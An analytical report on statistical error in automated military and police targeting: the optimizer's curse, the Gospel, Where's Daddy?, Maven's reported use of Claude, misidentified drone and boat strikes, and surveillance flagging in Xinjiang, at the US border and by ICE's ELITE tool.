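Suppose that the true values of 1,000 candidate targets follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and that the errors in estimating them follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the top estimate averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Because true values and errors vary equally, half of that estimate is error on average, and the top-ranked target's true value averages about 2.3.

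| Candidates | Average top estimate | Average true value of that target | Average value of the truly best target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Software that proposes more candidates finds better targets, but staff will also overestimate the top one by more. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, corrected some of their simulated figures and confirmed that the expected overestimate shrinks as the true values lie further apart. The problem is therefore minor for a commander choosing between an enemy headquarters and a lone lookout, but much worse for one ranking thousands of junior militants of nearly equal value, because errors in the estimates determine most of the order.

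The correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average of all the candidates:

corrected value = average + [S² / (S² + E²)] × (estimate − average)

S is the standard deviation of the true values and E is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example both are 1, so the fraction is 1/2 and the top estimate falls from 4.6 to 2.3. If E is the same for every target, the correction doesn't change the order. It still matters because a commander has to weigh the target's value against the civilians the attack may kill, and the uncorrected figure could seem to justify twice as many deaths.

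If some estimates are less reliable than others, shrinking them can change the order. Suppose the average is 0 and S is 1. An estimate of 4.0 from one vague report, with an E of 2, shrinks to 0.8. An estimate of 2.0 from much better evidence, with an E of 0.5, shrinks only to 1.6, so its target now ranks first.

Staff must estimate S and E. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and the statistician's own, published a year later, both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method uses the whole set of estimates to work out how widely true values vary. To measure their errors, staff would also need to compare old estimates with what the targets turned out to be, which they can't do if nobody assesses the strikes.

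Shrinking adds no information about any particular target, so it cannot reveal that a building has become a school. It also cannot correct a bad definition of value, or an error that affects every target equally, since the average is then wrong too.

### Target banks

Staff can rank targets faster if they have prepared a list in advance. *How Israel is 'bombing Gaza blind' with old intelligence* (Trew, 2020) describes the target bank for Gaza, based on interviews with two anonymous members of the Israeli air force. Each entry had an expiry date, after which researchers needed two new sources to renew the entry. But there were too few researchers, so some entries went unchecked for more than a year. In wartime, staff chose targets from the bank whether or not the entries were up to date. One of the men said researchers were under pressure to produce new targets, were rewarded for it, and found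 rechecking old ones a hassle.

On 14 November 2019, an Israeli strike killed nine members of the Abu Malhous family, five of them children, in a group of shacks in central Gaza. Trew's sources had not worked on this strike, but said protocol required staff to check such flimsy structures every few months. The army said it had first listed the site that June and had vetted it several times, most recently days before the attack. If so, the entry had not expired, and staff had vetted the site several times without noticing a family that, according to neighbours, had lived there since at least 2007. The army later accepted that civilians had been present. It declined to comment on the servicemen's specific allegations about the bank.

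The American target database has similar problems. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a Decoder article citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the school site in Minab in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which still listed the building as a naval facility.

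A target bank can also run out. The second serviceman said that this happened during the 2014 war in Gaza, and that the air force had orders to keep dropping bombs anyway, to "make noise". A military in this position has a strong reason to want software that finds more targets.

### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow*, an article from an American association for military communications specialists, describes it as the last of three systems: the Alchemist collects information, Fire Factory sorts it into categories, and the Gospel uses these to produce possible targets. The article's explanation comes from Tal Mimran, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who has taken part in Israeli deliberations over targets.

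Supporters mainly emphasise its speed, but their figures vary widely. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war, which would be 730 times as fast. Mimran said the Gospel provides about 200 targets in seven to ten days, while a team of 20 to 30 officers would need about 300 days, which would make it 30 to 43 times as fast. Neither man gave the share of targets that staff had identified correctly.

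Mimran argues that human teams in a long war use up the targets they know well and then settle for weaker intelligence, and reports having seen this lead to violations of the law of war. With the Gospel, Mimran says, the 200th target is essentially as good as the first. That may be true if plenty of good targets remain. But a military that attacks the best targets first will eventually reach weaker ones, and it will reach them sooner with faster software.

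A source who worked in the target division, which the army created in 2019 to speed up target production with AI, described a different priority. "We are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate," the source told +972 Magazine, adding that there was no time to examine each one in depth. Judging staff this way rewards them as much for a doubtful target as for a well-supported one. Trew's sources had described the same incentive three years earlier, so the Gospel did not create the incentive, but it let staff respond on a much larger scale. RUSI likewise concludes that the evidence suggests Israel's AI tools in Gaza were meant more for speed than for accuracy.

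The meaning of "value" could also change. The Israeli army classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war as "power targets", which include high-rises, banks and government offices. Three intelligence sources who had previously worked on such strikes said the purpose was to pressure Hamas by harming civilian society. One was told to look for high-rises where "half a floor" could be attributed to Hamas. On that account, height and location made a building desirable as a target once a Hamas office had made it permissible. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, said every one of these attacks had a legitimate military target.

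The IDF rejects this description of the Gospel. It says the system suggests objects more likely to have a military affiliation, and an analyst then examines the sources behind each suggestion. Another intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. These rules would not prevent superiors from demanding more targets or ensure that a busy analyst examines each suggestion thoroughly.

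### Where's Daddy?

Where's Daddy? is a tracking program that alerts a targeting officer when a marked man enters his family's home. Human Rights Watch says only that it "purports to determine" when a target is at a location. If the program relies on the target's phone, it can only establish that the phone is there. B. said most of the mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and that the army then bombed the man who had it, along with his family.

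Intelligence officers told Abraham that the army chose to strike men at home because it was convenient. Software could link everyone in Gaza to a home, whereas finding a man during military activity took more work. "It's much easier to bomb a family's home," said an officer identified as A. The program picked out whichever of the thousands of marked men had just come home, rather than the most dangerous, so ease of reach counted for more than military value in deciding who died first.

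It also made civilian harm more likely. A man is easiest to find at home at night, which is also when his wife and children are most likely to be there. A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians, who would usually be women and children.

Output goals also affected the tracking list. One source added about 1,200 people to it on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, although these people had not become more dangerous that day. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to have made.

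The army chose bombs according to the target's rank. Three sources said it used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the expensive ones. If a junior militant lived in a high-rise, the army would not use a precise "floor bomb" on him and left him alone. If he lived in a building of a few floors, it could destroy the whole building, so the attacks on the least important men did the most harm to their neighbours. A planner would get roughly the same result from the assignment formula by including a cost for weapons but none for civilians, since the formula would then assign the cheapest bomb to the least valuable target.

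In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF said it chooses munitions on operational and humanitarian grounds, taking nearby civilians into account. It called unguided bombs standard weaponry that aircraft can release with high precision, and said a clear majority of the munitions it used were guided. American intelligence estimated that about 45 percent of the munitions used in Gaza were unguided, according to a CNN report that Abraham cites. That estimate is consistent with the army's statement that most were guided, but it doesn't show which bombs the army used on junior militants. The IDF's published account of its data tools covers the Gospel and Lavender but not Where's Daddy?.

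Abraham's sources disagree about how long this lasted. One, E., said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for a week or two at most and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said the tracking list did not include everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza.

### How Maven matches targets to weapons

In American planning, a specialist called a "weaponeer" matches targets to available munitions. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists this matching as one of Maven's three core functions, along with generating targets and assessing strike damage.

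*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven finds the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, then generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Commanders can list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder adds that Maven recommends weapons based on stockpiles and past performance.

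These inputs closely match the terms of the assignment formula. Strategic importance is a(i), past performance gives an estimate of p(i,j), and the stockpile is D(j). None of these accounts explains how Maven weighs these inputs, or whether expected civilian harm affects the ranking or only rules out some strikes.

Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) quotes an interview in which Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the system, described the gain in speed. He said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while for Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. Even at 12 hours a day, that comes to about five minutes per target.

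### What Claude did in Iran

By the start of the war with Iran, the military was using Anthropic's Claude inside Maven. The Washington Post, as quoted on a personal blog by Reece (2026), reported that Maven, "powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", gave precise coordinates and prioritised the targets by importance. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Post's report as reprinted in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Decoder's article on the Minab strike says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this probably confuses the number struck with the number suggested. The Decoder's own earlier article also says "hundreds".

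The New York Times (2026), drawing on officials' accounts of the Minab investigation, describes a smaller role for Claude. It says Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One also says Claude does not directly recommend targets, and calls it a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other parts work together. Maven was already combining data and assessing damage before it included any language model.

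These accounts may describe the same work in different terms. The Post credited Maven and Claude together, so another part of Maven could have found the targets while Claude answered the officers' questions about them. "Point of interest" can also mean something close to a target. Katrina Manson told Democracy Now! that American officers used the term in Ukraine for "everything short of a target", because the United States did not want to count as a direct participant in the war. Ukrainian forces hit one such point, a mobile missile launcher, 18 minutes after the Americans passed it on. If a point of interest comes with coordinates and a priority, it is in practice a target nomination, even if an officer still has to approve it.

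Claude's influence would also depend on whether it affected the order of the list. A model that only summarises files can still mislead an officer by omitting something. If it also sorts hundreds of candidates, it affects which ones tired staff look at first and which they never reach. Nobody has published a test of how well Claude did either job in Maven. Klare reports that the Pentagon has since recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role.

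## Strikes on people whose movements were misread

Ranking helps only if staff have correctly identified each candidate target. Haste explains some misidentifications, but it cannot fully explain the one in Kabul in August 2021, when an American targeting cell followed one car for about eight hours and still mistook an aid worker for a bomber.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days earlier, an Islamic State bomber had attacked Kabul airport, where American forces were evacuating people from Afghanistan. The Americans expected another attack. They had a tip that a white Toyota Corolla held a package of explosives, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023), and they watched for such a car at a compound they believed Islamic State was using. The white Corolla they followed belonged to Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation.

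Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes three of the observations that counted against Ahmadi. Airwars adds that the cell used his driving habits to infer that he was a militant.

| What the cell saw | What it took this to mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at the compound | The car in the tip | Corollas are the commonest cars in Afghanistan, and the compound was not an Islamic State site |
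| Another man handing the driver a laptop bag | A repeat of the method used at the airport | His boss gave him a laptop bag |
| The driver filling large containers | Explosives | Water for his home, where the supply was erratic |
| The way he drove | A militant's driving | A working day with several stops |

Suppose Kabul had 20,000 white Corollas and the tip was true. The chance that any particular one was the bomber's would be 1 in 20,000. Only its link to the compound made this Corolla more suspicious than the others. Because the cell was wrong about the compound, it had almost no evidence against the car.

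A Reaper drone fired a missile at the car outside Ahmadi's home. It killed three men and seven children, the youngest aged two, according to the list of victims published by CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war. Military analysts reported within minutes that civilians might have been killed, and within three hours they judged that at least three children had been, according to a New York Times account quoted by Common Dreams. But on 1 September, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous" and said it had killed an Islamic State "facilitator" (Washington Examiner, *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*). The Pentagon later called it a tragic mistake.

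The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed a series of errors and found no criminal negligence. One error was failing to notice a child just before the strike, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). The published findings describe people misreading video and do not mention software. A program that detects people might have spotted the child, which gives some support to the Maven team member who thought AI would have saved the family, but it could not have detected that the containers held water.

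### Confirmation bias

The Intercept (2021) reported that Said also blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and believe evidence that fits what one already suspects, so longer surveillance can make analysts more wrong.

Suppose analysts start with a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a driver is a bomber. During the day they see him do eight ordinary things, each as likely for an aid worker as for a bomber. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 5 percent. But if the analysts treat each act as twice as likely for a bomber, they double the odds eight times, to 256 to 19, which is a probability of 93 percent. Another hour of similar video would make them surer still without adding any evidence. The same caution applies to the days of surveillance that General Petraeus cited in defence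 of the Takhar strike.

The eight acts are also not independent, since an aid worker's job would explain the office visits, the laptop and the passengers. An analyst learns more by asking how often an ordinary driver in the same city would do the same thing, and what a bomber would probably do that this man has not done. Asking only whether each act fits a bomb plot is less useful because the answer will keep being yes.

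### El Buur, 1 April 2018

In Somalia, Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her daughter Mariam, 4, got a lift with five men in a Toyota pickup. An American special operations task force that had spent months working on the target was watching by drone. Staff logged each adult male ("ADM") who got in. They recorded Luul as one of the men and missed Mariam, according to the Pentagon investigation that The Intercept (2023) obtained through a freedom of information request.

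The staff argued over whether the truck held four people or five. Their most experienced analyst counted six after watching the recording repeatedly, and Somali officials said there were seven. After the first strike, staff saw what they took to be one survivor running from the truck. It was Luul carrying Mariam, and another missile killed them both about 60 metres away. Anyone would run from a burning truck, so the running was no evidence of who this was.

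Mistaking Luul for a man mattered because the rules protected men less. A later review by the Biden administration found that in some countries, the requirement of "near certainty" that a strike would not harm civilians reportedly applied only to women and children. Under the rule described by Donald Bolduc, who led American special operations in Africa when the rules changed, any military-age male seen with suspected al-Shabaab members in the group's territory counted as a legitimate target, so a civilian man could lose his protection by accepting a lift from them.

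The staff were partly right about the truck. Somali officials said the driver headed al-Shabaab's local police and a passenger collected its taxes. They were less sure whether a poet and a community elder were members or simply had to deal with the group that governed the area. The fifth man, Yusuf Dahir Ali, was a student going home for the school break. The mattresses and pillows in the back and the passengers getting in along the way fitted a shared rural journey at least as well as a military one.

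The investigator concluded that time was the biggest factor in misidentifying Luul. Staff had felt pressure to strike quickly, but the reasons do not appear in the unredacted pages. One had six months' experience of analysing drone video, and the investigator wrote elsewhere that some members had none. Sarah Harrison, then a Pentagon lawyer, has asked why nobody reassessed whether civilians were present before the second attack. The investigation nevertheless found that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement, and that "nothing in the strike procedures" had caused the error. If that is correct, the procedures allowed staff to strike while they disagreed about how many people they were targeting.

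US Africa Command first announced that it had killed "five terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it acknowledged that the strike had killed a woman and a child. The error was made by people watching video. Maven had reached Somalia the December before the strike, but nothing published connects the two.

### Datta Khel, 17 March 2011

In Pakistan, the CIA attacked a gathering in Datta Khel, a town in North Waziristan. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, reconstructs the strike from interviews with survivors and relatives and from earlier reporting. Several dozen men had sat down in two large circles near the bus depot. Missiles killed about 42 of them. American officials, speaking anonymously, insisted that the dead were militants and had behaved like militants.

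The men were holding a jirga, a council of elders, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. Most were tribal leaders or others with a stake in it, and some worked for the Pakistani government. Four members of a local Taliban group reportedly attended because the elders could not settle the dispute without them.

From the air, a jirga can look like a militant meeting because both bring together many men, and in North Waziristan some of the men at either would carry guns. But a jirga would also meet in daylight, in the middle of a town, for a long time, which is riskier for militants who know that drones are overhead. Even if analysts identified the four Taliban members correctly, they had no evidence against the other nine-tenths of the gathering.

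The elders had told the local Pakistani military post about the meeting ten days earlier. The CIA could have learned this by asking, but it may have been reluctant to ask because it suspected that Pakistani officials warned militants of coming strikes. The United States has never published an inquiry, so nobody outside the government knows what the analysts saw or which explanations they considered. No public evidence suggests that software analyzed the pattern.

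### Barisha, October 2019

Software reportedly played a part when American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, most American surveillance was pointed at the compound, and Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it.

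The vehicle's passenger, Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. They had bought coffee and pumpkin seeds on the way. Helicopters fired on them about 300 metres from the raid, killing both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm.

Maven seems to have correctly detected a vehicle, but a person then had to decide what it was doing there. Troops in the middle of a raid could have thought it was carrying Islamic State reinforcements, and a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 36 seconds. But villagers also drive home at night, and they would have had no warning of a secret raid. Shabibi's account does not indicate that anyone established who was in the vehicle before the helicopters fired.

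A correct detection can therefore lead to a wrongful strike. The three men might have got home if Maven had missed the vehicle as well, but the same detection might have saved American soldiers if the vehicle had been full of fighters. Barisha would count as a success in a test of how accurately Maven finds vehicles, so that kind of test cannot measure civilian harm.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review, but it never released the results.

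### Boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific

On 2 September 2025, American forces began attacking small boats they suspected of carrying drugs. The campaign had killed at least 248 people by early December 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). The 73rd attack the military has disclosed, on 30 November, killed six. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that US Southern Command, which runs the campaign, did not name the dead or give their nationalities. The command wrote on X that the boat was on an established trafficking route and that "confirmed intelligence" had revealed its involvement. It used the same wording after a strike on 5 December that killed two more.

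The selection criteria are secret, but officials and members of Congress have disclosed parts of them. According to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), General Francis Donovan, head of Southern Command, told Congress in March 2026 that the military considers both what a boat is doing and whether the people aboard belong to a designated terrorist organisation. The list of these organisations is also secret.

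Isacson and Walsh (2026) collect other reported details of the targeting in *Killing Spree*, a highly critical report for the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights organisation. The Washington Post reported that the original order required "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard were members of a listed group or affiliated with one, but did not require the military to identify anyone. The Post's sources said officials judged affiliation by the boat's route, intercepted communications and the presence of drugs. But in June 2026, Senator Tim Kaine said the targeting staff used three criteria, which he could not disclose, and that evidence of drugs on board was not one of them. Senator Rand Paul said weapons were not required either.

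This fits badly with the government's legal argument. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) reports that a classified Justice Department opinion treats the drugs as the lawful target because they earn money for cartels with which the United States is supposedly at war. If Kaine is right, the military can attack a boat without evidence that drugs are aboard. One official who had read the opinion told Turse that the strikes had killed people it did not cover. Southern Command replied that every target meets the opinion's criteria.

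The government has admitted that it does not know the identity of everyone it kills. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a briefing in October 2025 that officials needed only to prove a connection to a gang, even one "as much as three hops away", according to The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*. If everyone knew 50 people, three hops from one gang member could reach 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000 people. Many of these contacts would overlap, but three hops would probably still include nearly everyone in a fishing town with one active gang.

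Eleven people were aboard the first boat, an unusually large number for a boat carrying drugs. The targeting staff considered one of them a member of a listed group and the other ten affiliates. According to *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026), the crew apparently noticed an American aircraft and turned back towards Venezuela before the attack. Smugglers might turn back, but so might frightened passengers. Rear Admiral Brian Bennett answered "They could be" when asked in a classified briefing whether some of the dead could have been victims of human trafficking.

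Some of the crews did carry drugs. The Associated Press spoke to people who knew nine of the dead from the Venezuelan town of Güiria and nearby. Most were on their first or second smuggling trip, for $500 or more. They included labourers, a fisherman, a motorcycle taxi driver and a local crime boss. In these cases, the military may have read the boat's movement correctly and still been wrong to call everyone aboard a "narco-terrorist". Other victims may have had no part in smuggling. The families of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two Trinidadians killed in October 2025, say in a lawsuit that the men were travelling home from work in Venezuela. The route and type of boat are weak evidence of who is aboard, because boats that take drugs out often bring passengers back.

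Stopping and searching a boat can show whether the suspicion about it was right. The Coast Guard carried out 25 drug interdictions between April and June 2026, detaining 45 suspects and seizing nearly 21 tons of cocaine. In the same three months, the military struck at least 19 boats and killed about 56 people. The Coast Guard's searches also give a rough error rate. Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, one in five of the boats it stopped on suspicion had no contraband. At that rate, about 15 of the 73 disclosed attacks would have hit a boat carrying no contraband. The military may choose its targets from better or worse intelligence than the Coast Guard had, and sinking the boats destroys most of the evidence that could settle the question.

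No inquiry has settled the question either. At the end of June, the Pentagon's inspector general was still examining whether the strikes had followed the standard targeting process. According to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026), a Pentagon report in August claimed that the boat strikes had killed no civilians. That claim is weak evidence because the military classes everyone it kills as a terrorist without establishing who they were.

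It is not publicly known whether software helps choose the boats. *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*, an article in the newsletter The After-Action Report, found that Southern Command has Maven and once used it to identify a drug-running boat, which a crew then boarded. The command would not say whether it uses Maven for the strikes. A source told the newsletter that Special Operations Command was adamant that it had not. Donovan told a Senate committee that "only humans" had been involved in the targeting process the night before, but he also said that "the data was helping us make decisions". His statements do not rule out software that finds or sorts boats before a person decides.

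Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer for whistleblowers, argues that Maven is likely involved because the military must find small, fast boats across a huge area and the strikes come at an unrelenting pace. Her point about the area is reasonable, since Maven's image recognition suits that task. The pace is much weaker evidence, because 73 attacks in 15 months is about five a month, which a human staff could easily manage.

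### Errors that recur

Analysts have misread ambiguous behaviour in less famous cases too. On 11 May 2017, during the campaign against Islamic State, the US-led coalition attacked a vehicle because of its speed, according to declassified documents reviewed by Airwars. Officials who watched the footage afterwards quickly recognised the dead as children. Drivers speed up for many reasons in a war, including fear of aircraft.

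Analysts can also lose a target, for example when a car passes under a bridge and the camera picks up a similar one on the other side. If a drone crew has a 98 percent chance of finding the right car each time it disappears, the chance that they are still following it after 20 disappearances is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent. Nothing public suggests that the Kabul crew lost Ahmadi's car this way. They had the wrong car from the start, so following it perfectly could not correct the error. In Takhar, analysts confused two men in a similar way when they decided that a phone had changed hands.

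| Error | Case | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading ordinary acts as hostile | Kabul | Ask how often innocent drivers do the same, and give the video to an analyst who has not heard the tip |
| Guilt by place | Kabul | Confirm who uses the compound before following cars from it |
| Guilt by company | Datta Khel | Identify the others present and ask whether a public meeting is due |
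| Miscounting and mislabelling people | El Buur | Hold fire until analysts agree on who is in the truck, and look again before a second missile |
| Treating a detection as a threat | Barisha | Establish where the vehicle is heading and who is in it |
| Treating everyone aboard as a trafficker | Boat strikes | Stop and search the boat |
| Following the wrong object | Kabul, Takhar | Look for a feature that separates the suspect from similar cars or people |

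## The same methods in policing, border control and deportation

When a Coast Guard crew stops a boat, it finds out whether its suspicion was right. Police and immigration officers can do the same on land by questioning a driver and searching the car, and they can then let the person go. A judge may later ask why they chose that car. How much these checks protect people depends on what the officers do with a flag and whether the judge learns about the flag.

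### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is one of the main systems that Chinese authorities use to monitor people in Xinjiang, a western region with 13 million Turkic Muslims, most of them Uyghurs. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines the mobile app that connects police and other officials to the platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and reverse-engineered it with Cure53, a Berlin security firm, to learn what it prompts officials to record and which tasks it sends them.

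The platform tracks phones, vehicles and identity cards around the region, and uses records of electricity consumption and visits to petrol stations. Officials add information they collect in person, including people's blood types and the colour of their cars.

Many of the platform's rules are simple conditions, unlike SKYNET's trained model. The platform alerts police when someone uses a phone registered to another person, consumes more electricity than normal, or leaves their home area without permission. The app also lists 36 types of people for officials to investigate, including those who have stopped using a smartphone. Anyone who reads such rules can predict many of their mistakes, such as flagging a teenager who borrows a parent's phone.

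An official receives a name, a reason and a task, such as finding out why a household's electricity use has risen. The app lists innocent explanations to choose from, including new appliances and building work. The official may also search the person's phone for any of 51 internet tools that the authorities consider suspicious, including WhatsApp. Unlike the drone crew in Kabul, the official can question people in person. But the app also scores officials on how well they carry out their tasks, which may make them reluctant to close a case without finding anything.

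A police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019 gives the clearest figures on what happens to people after the platform flags them. In one week of June 2017, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds of those flagged lost their liberty. Human Rights Watch later analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Terrorism or extremism was the reason listed for only about a tenth of them, while the reason listed for one woman was that she had received calls from her sister abroad.

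The Chinese government describes the camps as vocational training centres that protected the region from terrorism and extremism, and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. Its embassy in London called the leaked documents fabrications. The government also points out that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since the campaign began. Even if the campaign did prevent attacks, that would be weak evidence that the platform identified dangerous people accurately. BuzzFeed News' *Here’s How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims* puts the number of people affected by the camps at more than a million, and detaining that many could remove a few dangerous people even if the police chose the rest badly. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

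Nobody can give a false alarm rate for the platform, because that would require a definition of a real suspect. If the authorities treat unusual electricity use as a sign of untrustworthiness, and untrustworthiness as grounds for detention, they will never count detaining someone on that basis as a mistake.

### Border Patrol and suspicious journeys

The US Border Patrol, part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP) in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), monitors millions of drivers, many of them far from any border, according to an Associated Press investigation carried in PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025). It uses cameras that read licence plates, some of them hidden in ordinary traffic equipment. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) adds that the Border Patrol had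 access to plate data from other federal, state and local agencies and from private companies.

The Conveyance Monitoring and Predictive Recognition System uses an algorithm to flag vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. It builds a pattern of life from each driver's destinations, how often they approach the border and how quickly they return, according to the San Antonio Observer's *Border Patrol’s Roadway Surveillance Flags Ordinary Trips As ‘Suspicious’ And Triggers Detentions*. CBP has not published the rule or threshold for flagging a vehicle. A smuggler collecting a load might make a quick return trip to a border town, but so might a saleswoman with a morning meeting. Smugglers are also rare among millions of drivers, so, as in SKYNET's search for couriers, most flags could fall on innocent people even if the false alarm rate were low.

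According to Latin Times, local police who receive a tip from Border Patrol agents make what officers call a "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stop, citing speeding, a minor equipment fault or tinted windows. In 2022, deputies near San Antonio stopped and searched the car of Alek Schott, a Houston man who had made an overnight trip to a town in the border region. They found nothing. Schott sued, and the case revealed a group chat in which Border Patrol agents and local officers shared information about drivers.

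CBP told the Associated Press that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, within a strict policy framework and the limits of the Constitution. Within days, Senator Edward Markey wrote to the agency to demand details. By February 2026, privacy advocates had mapped dozens of readers in California that appeared to belong to the Border Patrol and wanted the state to withdraw the permits for them (Fry and Johnson, 2026, *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network*).

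The programme also covers people's finances. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) identified Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors, Spokane and Laredo. The teams study financial activity and pass names to local police. CBP would not tell Cox whether other sectors have such teams, what financial activity they monitor or whether they obtain warrants for it.

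### ELITE

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another DHS agency, arrests and deports people from inside the United States. Palantir, the company behind Maven, built ICE a tool called Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, or ELITE. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed the tool in January 2026. ELITE puts potential deportation targets on a map, opens a dossier on each and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. According to IBTimes UK, the score runs from 0 to 100, and the dossier contains a photograph, date of birth, immigration registration number and last known address. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services and other sources, including Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to Fortune (2026).

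The score measures only how reliable the system considers the address, so a high score such as 95 is not evidence that the person is in the country illegally. People appear on the map because they have what officers call an "immigration nexus". Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports testimony that this could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities. It could cover people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens.

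Officers have also used the map to choose areas. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes an ICE official's testimony, which 404 Media obtained, that officers go to "a more dense population" and skip a house with one pin and a 10 percent chance that the person lives there. Palantir objects that the tool is not for ranking places by how many people ICE might detain there.

A hypothetical apartment complex shows the problem with choosing locations by the density of pins. Suppose 300 people live there and ELITE shows 20 pins, each for a different person and each with an independent 30 percent chance of being current. The chance that at least one of the 20 people lives there is 1 − 0.7^20, or 99.9 percent, but on average only six of them will. An officer who stops a random resident in the car park therefore has a 2 percent chance of stopping one of the pinned people. If half of the six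 are citizens or lawful residents, the chance of stopping a pinned person who is deportable is 1 percent.

ICE officers used similar methods in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025. A field office sent them to an apartment complex that one officer called "target rich". They read out licence plates at random to a colleague, who looked up the owners. When a man got into a white van whose owner was on a target list, they followed it without confirming who was driving. During the operation they arrested a woman whom court papers call M-J-M-A-. An officer photographed her and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app. The first search returned a "similar person", and a second returned somebody else.

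US District Judge Mustafa Kasubhai called the officers' later claims about possible smuggling or trafficking unfounded and pretextual. Kasubhai also cited sworn testimony from someone who had used ELITE that its leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". The testimony included no error rate, and neither ICE nor Palantir has published one.

The official description is much narrower. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the department's inventory of AI systems, describes a tool in operation since June 2025 that uses language models to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, with officers checking the results before acting. DHS therefore decided that ELITE is not "high-impact", a category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. FedScoop counted 46 DHS systems that the department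 had presumed to be high-impact and then downgraded. These systems do not have to meet the standards for high-impact AI.

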